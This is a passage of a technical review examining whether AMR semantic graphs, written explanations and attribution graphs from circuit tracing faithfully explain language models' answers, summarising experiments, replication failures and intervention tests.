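Passing the test also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a model can mention an adjective without giving the real reason for its answer. As in SalKG, the highlights come from an earlier model, so they show what influenced that model, not necessarily what influenced the one writing the explanation.

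### What removal can miss

Removing part of a graph can produce an input unlike any the model saw in training. The answer may then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing fact was unimportant. This probably happened when Raman and colleagues deleted nearly all of ConceptNet. Inserting words can produce equally unnatural inputs. Yuan and colleagues print a ComVE input, apparently an altered one, that reads "when it rains humidity forms amaranthine".

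Facts can also substitute for each other. Suppose two facts support an answer, and its probability is 0.8 with both and 0.3 with neither:

| Facts in the graph | If either fact is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only one | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose two facts together raise an answer's probability by 0.5. If either fact alone is enough to do this, removing one changes nothing, so both get a removal score of 0. If both are needed, each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to twice the real effect. One solution is to use Shapley values, which average each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Each fact then gets 0.25 in both cases, so the total is right, but the scores no longer show whether either fact was enough or both were needed. Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 facts would also require about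 a million versions of the graph.

The text can substitute for the graph in the same way, so removing a ConceptNet fact may change nothing if the question's wording already points to the answer.

The same problem occurs with language models that read a graph as part of their input. *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) removes nodes and edges from graphs of stories and measures how much the model's answer changes. Such a graph may have separate nodes for "Dr. Watson" and "Watson", which splits the information about him and makes the removal scores unreliable. *XGRAG* therefore merges nodes with similar names first. This helps with duplicates, but not with two different facts that support the same answer.

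XGRAG also divides every score by the largest one for that question. If the two largest changes are 0.02 and 0.01, they become 1 and 0.5, so a part that hardly mattered looks decisive. To evaluate the explanations, Li and colleagues treat the parts of the graph most similar to the answer as correct. For the answer "They set off to wash clothes", a node called "Clothes" counts as correct whether or not the model used it. XGRAG's 14.81% improvement over an earlier text-based method therefore shows that its explanations resemble the answers more closely, but not that they are more faithful.

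None of these studies removed parts of an AMR graph, where a single deletion can reverse the meaning. For the question "What would a child not take to school?", deleting the :polarity edge makes the graph represent the opposite question, while the text encoder's input still contains "not". If the answer then changes, the contradiction between the graph and the text might be the cause. Editing the sentence and parsing it again would avoid the contradiction, but it would change both inputs, so the experiment could no longer separate the graph's effect from the text's.

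## Giving AMR graphs to large language models

A large language model can read an AMR graph as plain text, without a graph encoder. A program parses the question, writes the graph with its brackets and role labels, and puts it in the prompt next to the question. As in the systems with a text encoder, the graph can explain the answer only if the model uses it, and the model could answer from the question alone.

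Most experiments address this indirectly, by measuring whether graphs improve the model's answers. If they do, the model must be using something the graphs added to the prompt. If they don't, the model may be ignoring the graphs, or reading them but getting no new information from them.

### Adding graphs to the prompt

AMR had improved older systems, including the one by Lim and colleagues, but those systems were trained on the graphs. In *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, Jin and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 five tasks, with and without AMR graphs from an automatic parser, and did no extra training. The scores below are all out of 100, but the metric varies by task. For example, paraphrases are scored by F1 and translations by overlap with a reference.

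| Task | Score without graphs | Change with graphs | Answers improved (%) | Answers worsened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two sentences are paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.48 | 20.16 |
| Translating English into German | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.45 | 21.17 |
| Naming the fallacy in an argument | 55.61 | −0.49 | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Checking protein interactions | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.84 | 11.66 |
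| Turning questions into database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.94 | 4.33 |

The graphs lowered four of the five scores. The new prompt did affect GPT-4's answers, since more than a third of them on the paraphrase task switched between right and wrong. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the graphs, because the prompt without graphs had GPT-4 answer first and then explain, while the prompt with graphs had it list what the two graphs had in common and how they differed before answering. Asking for the same list about the sentences alone would have separated the effect of the graphs from the effect of answering last.

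Idioms are one source of errors. The AMR graph of "Her swan song disappointed her fans" contains a song modified by a swan, so it looks more like the graph of "Her bird song disappointed her fans" than the graph of "Her final performance disappointed her fans". Adding graphs lowered the score by 6.63 and 8.78 points on two sets of paraphrases with slang.

Jin and colleagues found it hard to predict where a graph would help. Of the 143 features they examined, the number of named entities had the strongest link to graphs making answers worse, but its correlation of −0.063 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. Many of the answers that changed may have changed by chance.

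They also checked GPT-4's steps by hand for 50 pairs of sentences. It listed the similarities and differences between the graphs accurately, with an F1 score of 97%, but its verdict agreed with that list only 80% of the time. For about ten pairs, someone who took the list as the reason for the verdict would have been wrong. Agreement on the other 40 does not prove that GPT-4 based its verdict on the list, since a model that judged from the sentences alone would usually agree with an accurate list.

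In the name-finding test with human-made graphs, Jin and colleagues also deleted more and more of either the graph or the text from GPT-4's prompt. Deleting the graph barely lowered the score, but deleting the text lowered it drastically. GPT-4 evidently relied mostly on the text when it had both.

### Reading a graph without the sentence

Perhaps the models simply can't read AMR. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, tested this by giving small language models the text, the graph, or both. These are some of the scores when the prompt also included three solved examples:

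| Task | Model | Text only | Text and graph | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 52 | 48 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | Phi-3 | 80 | 79 | 52 |
| Summarising chats (SAMSum) | Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 79 | 79 |

Llama kept most of its performance when given only the AMR graph instead of the passage, and its chat summaries were as close to human-written ones as those it wrote from the text. It could also turn AMR graphs back into sentences that were on average 81% similar to the originals. But its ability to use the graphs is fragile. On SQuAD, its score with only the graph was 18 with no examples in the prompt, 48 with three and 26 with five.

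These results do not show that Llama understood the roles, because a written-out AMR graph contains most of the sentence's content words. The graph for "The church has cracks in the ceiling" includes church, crack-02 and ceiling, and a model could guess the meaning from those three without using the edges. Scrambling the role labels would show how much the edges contribute, but Raut and colleagues did not try this.

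They conclude that AMR can help with long texts, because adding graphs raised the similarity of Llama's chat summaries from 66% to 76% when the prompt had no examples. With three examples the gain shrank to one point, so the graphs added little beyond what a few examples provided. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B did not improve in the same way. On SNLI without examples, the graphs raised Phi-3's F1 score, averaged over the possible labels, from 27 to 39, but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 67%, so it gave more wrong answers.

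### Training on graphs, and a gain that disappeared

Language models see far more English than AMR during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SR-LLM*, thought this was why the graphs had not helped, and tried two remedies. One was to translate each graph into English. A rule turns the triple (see-01, ARG0, person) into "person is the doer of the action see-01", and a language model then polishes the result. On the paraphrase task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.59 without graphs, 36.41 with ordinary graphs and 44.77 with the English descriptions. The stronger GPT-4o-mini improved on only four of ten tasks. These scores are all averages over AMR, syntax trees and logical formulas.

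The other remedy was to fine-tune Llama on all ten tasks together, with a graph or formula added to half of the examples. This model scored 81.04 on the paraphrase task and 54.92 on SNLI, compared with 68.94 and 35.53 for a model trained only on text.

In September 2026, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan reported in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* that they could not reproduce these gains. They used the same Llama model and another of similar size, Qwen3-8B. They repeated nine of the ten tasks, leaving out the fallacy task because its artificial training questions were not available. They trained each model on all the tasks together and on each task separately, chose the best learning rate for each condition, and ran the experiments with five random seeds. These are some of the results for Llama when it trained on all the tasks together:

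| Task | Zhang: text only | Zhang: with added structure | Nguyen: text only | Nguyen: with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Protein interactions | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

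The large gains in the earlier study come from weak baselines. Its Llama baseline scored 35.5 on SNLI after training on 10,000 examples. SNLI has three possible answers, so that score is close to guessing, and even BERT gets about 91% right. The model had barely learned the task, and almost any change to its training might have helped. With a properly trained baseline, the gain shrinks from 19 points to 0.4. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiment was probably set up wrongly, but they could not find the exact fault because the code is not public.

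Testing two models on nine tasks with two ways of training gives 36 comparisons between text alone and text with AMR. Only two showed a statistically significant difference. Qwen did better without AMR on SNLI, and Llama did better with AMR on database queries. A difference counts as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so about two of the 36 comparisons should be significant even if AMR has no effect.

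The published averages don't quite fit these significance tests. Going by the averages and standard deviations, neither of the two reported differences would be significant, but Qwen's gain on database queries, from 59.2 to 61.9, and its loss on sorting news by topic, from 92.3 to 91.2, would be. Either way, the few significant differences point in opposite directions, and there is no general benefit.

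Nguyen and colleagues tried several ways to make AMR more useful to the models. They first taught both models to write sentences from AMR graphs. The models learned to do this nearly as well as a specialised system, but their scores on the tasks still didn't improve. Replacing the written graph with vectors from a graph encoder, a design closer to the systems of 2020, also brought no consistent gain. With a much larger Llama model of 70 billion parameters, AMR raised nine scores and lowered nine, though the researchers could run each test only once.

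Another possibility was that the tasks were too easy, since the models already scored over 90 on five of them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added four tasks with longer texts: finding the participants in an event, summarising news, judging deliberately difficult inferences, and answering logic questions about a passage. AMR did not clearly help on these either, even though most of the scores left plenty of room for improvement.

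### No gain does not mean no effect

An AMR graph contains mostly the same information as its sentence, so a model can use the graph without becoming more accurate. To test whether it influences the model's output, researchers have to change the graph so that it contradicts the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues came close to doing this. They picked 70 examples from each task whose AMR graphs were ambiguous or flawed, then corrected the graphs by hand with help from a parser. On the paraphrase examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.71 without graphs, 62.63 with English descriptions of the flawed graphs and 70.13 with descriptions of the corrected ones. Flawed graphs also lowered the scores on the other four tasks they report. These tests involved no fine-tuning, so the weak SNLI baseline does not affect them.

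With only 70 examples, one answer is worth about 1.4 points, so each result is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that a wrong graph can lower a model's accuracy even when a correct one hardly raises it. This is some evidence that the model uses the graph, but it doesn't show that a particular answer depended on it.

### A probe for missing relations

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that AMR fails to help because the models can already work out from a sentence who did what to whom. They tested this by measuring how surprising a model finds a description of those relations. The procedure is as follows:

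1. They took 300 sentences from the paraphrase task and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to remove those with very simple meanings. This left 178.
2. Claude turned the AMR graph of each sentence into short English statements. For a graph of "John gave Mary a book", the result would be something like "John gave a book. The recipient of the book was Mary."
3. They gave Llama or Qwen the original sentence and calculated how likely it found each successive word of the description.
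4. They repeated this with the AMR graph added to the sentence, and again with only the labels of the graph's nodes added. For John and Mary, these labels would be give-01, person, John, book and Mary, with no roles to connect them.

The measure is perplexity. If the model gives the n words of the description the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

```
perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × ... × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)
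```

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, this is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely words each time. In practice, the calculation uses the pieces of words that language models work with. These are the results for the two models before any fine-tuning:

| What the model reads | Llama | Qwen |
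|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4.42 | 19.11 |
| Sentence and AMR graph | 3.64 | 14.91 |
| Sentence and node labels | 3.72 | 14.34 |

The graph makes the description much less surprising to the models, but this alone doesn't show that they learn anything from its relations. The graph also lists the concepts that the description will mention, and it may lead the models to expect short, factual statements. The last row gives results for the node labels, which provide the concepts without the relations. If the models were learning who gave what to whom from the graph, most of the improvement should disappear without the roles. Instead, the labels alone account for about nine tenths of the improvement for Llama, and for Qwen they work slightly better than the whole graph.

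The descriptions somewhat favour the full graph because Claude wrote them from the parser's output. If the parser wrongly made Mary the giver, the description would repeat the mistake, and only the full graph would lead the model to expect it. Even so, the full graph has almost no advantage.

However, an average over all words can hide a small but important difference. In "The recipient of the book was Mary", only one or two words depend on knowing who received the book. Nguyen and colleagues also tested three fine-tuned versions of each model. With these included, the full graph gave slightly lower perplexity than the labels in six of eight cases, equal perplexity in one and higher perplexity in one. The roles may therefore add a little, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report whether the difference is more than chance.

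The probe also doesn't show how a model answers a question. A model may assign a high probability to Mary having received the book and still choose an answer because of its length. A model that could get the relations from the sentence might instead get them from the graph when given both.

None of the 13 tasks is commonsense question answering. The closest is logic questions, which are multiple-choice but come with a passage. On these questions, AMR changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +1.5 points. AMR would probably help even less with the blowfish question, because its graph lacks the everyday facts needed for the answer. These experiments don't show whether a large language model would use such facts if the graph were joined to ConceptNet.

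### When the model draws the graph

A language model can also generate an AMR graph along with its answer, but in 2023 such graphs were poor. In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to parse 30 sentences and judged the results by hand. Without examples, none of the models produced an acceptable graph. With five examples in the prompt, all their graphs had the right format, but only GPT-4 produced acceptable ones, about three out of 30.

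GPT-4 also made errors that unfamiliar notation does not explain. It parsed "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows" as two separate events, and made the same mistake when it described the sentence's structure in plain English. After Ettinger and colleagues corrected the format of its parses by hand, GPT-4 had a Smatch score of 0.51 on ten of the sentences, compared with 0.78 for AMRBart, a specialised parser.

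Training improves parsing a great deal. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, fine-tuned a Llama model with only three billion parameters on about 55,600 sentences with human-made graphs. The model reached a Smatch score of 0.804, not far below the 0.846 that Mansouri lists for LeakDistill on the same collection. But if a different model answers the question, the graph shows only the parser's analysis of the sentence.

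Language models may be better at correcting graphs than at generating them. In *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026) turn a graph from AMRBart back into a sentence. GPT-4o then compares this sentence with the original, part by part, and repairs the graph where the meanings differ. In one example, AMRBart's graph had the teacher leaving instead of the student, an error that hardly affects the Smatch score, and GPT-4o corrected it.

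On GrAPES, a collection of sentences that are difficult for parsers, the repairs raised the Smatch score from 0.800 to 0.822. A measure that also compares longer chains of nodes rose from 0.671 to 0.706. On an ordinary collection, the pipeline changed only about 6% of the graphs, and Smatch rose from 0.842 to 0.845. Yuen and colleagues note that parsers built directly on GPT-4o and Llama still score below AMRBart. The best language models of late 2026 are much more capable than all of these language models and may produce better graphs.

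### Why a correct graph may not explain the answer

Even a perfect AMR graph of the question would not show why a model chose its answer, because the graph depends only on the question. Two models that parse the question about heat correctly will produce the same graph, even if one chooses the steel spoon because metal conducts heat and the other because the spoon has the longest description.

A graph that the model writes after answering can't have influenced the answer. If the model writes the graph first, the answer may depend on it, but GPT-4's paraphrase verdicts show that a model can write an accurate analysis and then contradict it. In either case the graph is part of the model's output, unlike one recovered from its internal activations, so it needs the same tests as an explanation in ordinary sentences.

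Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared several kinds of written explanation. One of their six datasets was ECQA, which adds human explanations to CommonsenseQA. They put six solved questions in the prompt, with or without explanations, and measured how well four language models answered new questions:

| Explanations in the prompt | Average accuracy on ECQA (%) |
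|---|---|
| None | 79.1 |
| Written by the model being tested | 75.3 |
| Written by people | 77.3 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9 |
| Written by o3-mini | 78.0 |

Only GPT-4o-mini's explanations helped, and only by 0.8 points. Explanations were more useful on most of the other datasets. But an explanation can be useful in a prompt without being faithful, and its usefulness may not even depend on what it is about. When Dhaini and colleagues attached the human explanations to the wrong ECQA questions, accuracy stayed about the same, but mixing up GPT-4o-mini's explanations lowered it by 12 points.

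They also tested the faithfulness of the models' own explanations by intervening on them. In one test, the model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer, then reads the question and the edited explanation in a new session. If it gives that different answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

This shows that the model can follow an explanation it is given, but not that its original answer came from that explanation. Suppose a model chose the steel spoon for its length and then explained that steel conducts heat. If the edited version claims that cotton conducts heat best, a model that follows whatever explanation it is given will switch to the cotton hat. The original explanation would then count as faithful, even though conducting heat played no part in the choice. The explanations in this study were also unusual because the models wrote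 them for the correct answers to questions they had first got wrong, so the explanations could not have described how the models reached their first answers.

A second measure averages three checks, including whether the model detects that it can no longer answer once the question's key words are removed. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of scores on the second measure as faithful, which may explain part of the disagreement. If the editing test rated three quarters of the explanations as faithful, the two measures would disagree on at least half, however closely their rankings matched.

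For each measure of faithfulness, using it to choose explanations raised accuracy by an average of only about one point over choosing at random. On ECQA, the explanations that scored lowest for faithfulness on the editing test raised accuracy by 4.6 points, while those that scored highest raised it by only 2.2.

When the model draws a graph before answering, a more direct test would be to edit the graph in the same session and then let the model continue. Suppose the question is who is probably frightened when a dog chases a cat. One could swap ARG0 and ARG1 in the model's graph, so that the cat chases the dog. If the model still answers "the cat", the correct graph was not necessary for that answer. If it switches to "the dog", it has used the altered graph, but it might have answered "the cat" without drawing any graph. To check this, one would also need to let it answer without a graph.

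## Tracing a graph of the model's own computation

AMR-SG, QA-GNN and the system by Lim and colleagues all take their graphs from outside the model that answers the question, either from a parser or from ConceptNet. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a graph from the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a prompt. This graph, called an attribution graph, shows which internal units were active and how much each one affected the others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

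### Building the graph

A language model contains attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each word. The units of the MLP layers, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues get around this in five steps:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers with a different set of units, called features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each word. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
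2. They put this network in place of the MLP layers. It doesn't match them exactly, so they add the differences back as "error nodes". They also copy the attention patterns from the real model and hold them fixed. On that one prompt, the substitute then gives exactly the same output as the real model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature directly affects each later one.
4. They prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
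5. They read examples of text in which each remaining feature is active, name the features, and group those that play the same part.

In step 3, holding the attention patterns fixed makes the effects simple to add up:

```
edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t
input to t       = sum of all edges into t
```

For example, suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is the product, 1.5. If the other edges into the Austin feature are 0.8 and −0.3, its total input is 2.0, most of it from Texas. The edge value is the node's contribution to that input, whereas an attention weight gives only a node's share in a mixture.

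Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the method ignores the signs of the edge weights and converts the weights of the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along each path from a node to the output, and adds up the products to get the node's influence. If Dallas supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 0.5 of the input to the output, the path through Texas gives Dallas an influence of 0.3. A direct edge from Dallas to the output with a share of 0.1 would raise this to 0.4. Pruning by influence typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth.

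### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph, after grouping, contains both a two-step route and a shortcut:

```
Dallas  → Texas         → say Austin
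capital → say a capital → say Austin
Dallas  → say Austin                  (shortcut)
```

"Say Austin" stands for features that promote the word "Austin" as the next word. The "state" features also contribute to Texas.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the real model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. When they suppressed "say a capital", the most likely completion was "Texas", so the Texas features alone do not produce "Austin". Suppressing one group, apparently "state", only lowered the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 91%.

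The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. They did the same with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Features in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely completion | Probability (%) |
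|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97 |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78 |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92 |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66 |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93 |

Aglionby and Teufel trained new models on the wrong graphs, whereas this test changes one step inside an already trained model and leaves the prompt unchanged, so it still says "Dallas" in every case. The answer changes to the capital that fits the new step, which is strong evidence that the model uses that step. The shortcut from Dallas was too weak to keep the answer at Austin.

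The evidence for the details of the graph is less direct. Setting activations to −2 or 8 times their normal value may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Ameisen and colleagues usually try the intervention at several layers and report the one with the largest effect. The tests also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can't detect any effect the change would normally have on those patterns.

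### The same steps in other models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced the effects of the model's own neurons, which avoids the errors of a substitute network. They found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed the same six groups as in Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

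In most of 50 test questions about state capitals, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. However, a diagram of 23 neurons leaves out over 90% of the neurons that the method identified as important.

Anthropic released tools for tracing open-weights models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used them to trace Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the rest. In 97 cases, the graph contained a group of features for the right state or country. Suppressing this group made the right answer less likely and amplifying it made the right answer more likely, including on questions the model had first answered wrongly.

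### Comparison with an AMR graph

The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin looks like a path in ConceptNet, but its edges have no labels for the relations between places. The first edge means only that the Dallas features made the Texas features more active, though a person may read it as "Dallas is in Texas".

| | AMR graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node | a concept in the sentence | a feature active at one position in the prompt, or a group of them |
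| Edge | a role, such as ARG0 | the size and sign of one feature's effect on another |
| Source of the labels | the PropBank lexicon and AMR's guidelines | a person or language model that interprets the features |
| Error | a difference from the sentence's meaning | a difference from the model's computation |

The question doesn't mention Texas, so its AMR graph would not contain Texas. The attribution graph contains Texas because the model supplied it. If a model wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma, an accurate attribution graph would have to include Oklahoma.

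Smatch can compare an AMR graph with one written by an expert, but nobody can write a reference graph of what a model computed, so researchers have to test such graphs by intervening on the model. Arora and colleagues use two measures, which they test on sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right verb form. They calculate m for the unmodified model, with the neurons outside the graph fixed at their average values, with the neurons in the graph fixed that way, and with all of them fixed.

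```
faithfulness = (m(graph only) − m(none)) / (m(whole) − m(none))
completeness = (m(others only) − m(none)) / (m(whole) − m(none))
```

Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 4.6 with only the graph's neurons, 1.4 with only the other neurons and 1 with none. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect graph would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Faithfulness measures whether the graph's neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, and completeness measures whether the model can produce it without them. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both.

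Neither measure tests whether the labels are correct. Two graphs with the same neurons get the same scores even if a group is labelled "Texas" in one and "cattle" in the other. Ameisen and colleagues describe labelling mistakes in their work on addition. From examples of text, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. A "Texas" label can't be checked this way because nobody can list every sentence about Texas.

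Labelling is also slow, and a researcher can take one to two hours to fully annotate a graph by hand. Patel and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 mini instead, at about five cents for a small graph. To check the labels, they gave a language model a group's description and ten pieces of text, and asked which five activated the group's features. It was right about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, whether people or GPT-5 mini had made the groups. The labels are therefore informative but imprecise. On arithmetic questions, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the steps that earlier research had found.

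*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to base the labels on more evidence. A language model writes four or five variants of the prompt with different names, and the method groups features by how they respond to these variants.

### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, so the Dallas graph is not typical. Each graph explains only one output token (a word or piece of a word), and they have not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

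One cause of failure is the substitute network. On prompts where a small 18-layer model was right but not very confident, its largest substitute network predicted the same next word only 50% of the time without the error nodes. The error nodes make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them, and they can dominate a graph when the prompt is unusual.

The substitute could match the model's output perfectly and still work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both networks and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains are less trustworthy than short ones.

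The fixed attention patterns cause a more serious problem for commonsense question answering. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year World War II ended, with the choices (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model correctly answered B. The main path in the graph ran from a feature that responds to text after "(B)" to the answer "B", but it didn't explain why the model preferred 1945. The model made that choice through its attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. They later found three crucial features that respond to correct choices, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

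CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA questions are multiple choice, with a letter for each candidate answer. Asking the model to write out its chosen answer instead of the letter wouldn't help much, because when a model copies a word from the prompt, the graph mostly shows an edge from that word to the output. It would be better to leave out the candidates and trace an open completion, such as "A blowfish lives in the".

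### Commonsense questions

The Dallas question tests factual recall, not common sense. Each step has a single answer that one could look up, and researchers know in advance to look for Texas. For "What do audiences clap for?", the intermediate step is much less clear, and there may be more than one. Finding the right step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals is therefore weak evidence of how often tracing would work on CommonsenseQA.

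No published study appears to trace a language model's answer to a commonsense question and then change that answer by intervening on a step. The closest is *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026), which used GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, with 300 questions from each of three datasets, including ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA. StrategyQA questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, need unstated steps.

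Meherab and colleagues extracted 256 features from one layer of the model, of which 13 are active on each question. For each dataset, they took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a linear model that predicts each feature from the others. The linear model's weights are the edges of their graph. To test the graph, they set a feature to zero and measured how much the predictions for its neighbours changed. Features with many outgoing edges had on average 5.65 times the effect of random ones, while a comparison between random features gave a ratio of 1.03.

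These interventions take place in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2. If a feature has an activation of 2 and an edge of 0.3 to another feature, setting it to zero changes the prediction for the second feature by 0.6, whatever would happen in GPT-2. The design of the comparison also favours the chosen features. Random features often have no outgoing edges and therefore no effect, which is why many of the ratios reached the upper limit of 10. Meherab and colleagues do not report whether any answer changed. They also fit one graph per dataset and label its features with numbers, so the graph can't explain a particular answer in words.

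### Agent and patient in the activations

An attribution graph has no role labels, but a model might still represent who does what to whom. This is hard to distinguish from grammar and word order. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) uses the example of a tiger that punches a panther. The tiger is the agent (the doer) in "the tiger punched the panther" and the patient (the one affected) in "the tiger was punched by the panther", but it is the subject and comes first in both. A unit that is active for the tiger in both sentences may represent the subject, but it can't represent the agent.

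*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looked for semantic roles in models of four sizes, from 0.4 million to 57 million parameters. It used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations while the model is kept fixed. The results suggest that models pick up information about roles from ordinary text. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so the study also disabled the neurons associated with each role.

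Neurons associated with time were important in models of every size. Disabling the agent neurons made the smaller models perform worse, as expected if the models used them, but made the larger models perform better. In the larger models, the neurons for different roles also interfered with one another. An explanation that labelled the agent neurons "ARG0" and gave them as a reason for a larger model's success would therefore be wrong, even though the neurons are associated with the agent. These experiments measured how well the models handled roles, but did not test whether changing a role changes the answer to a commonsense question.

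The largest of these models is less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Even within this study, the agent neurons had different functions in the smaller and larger models, so the results are a poor guide to what such neurons do in Llama or Haiku.
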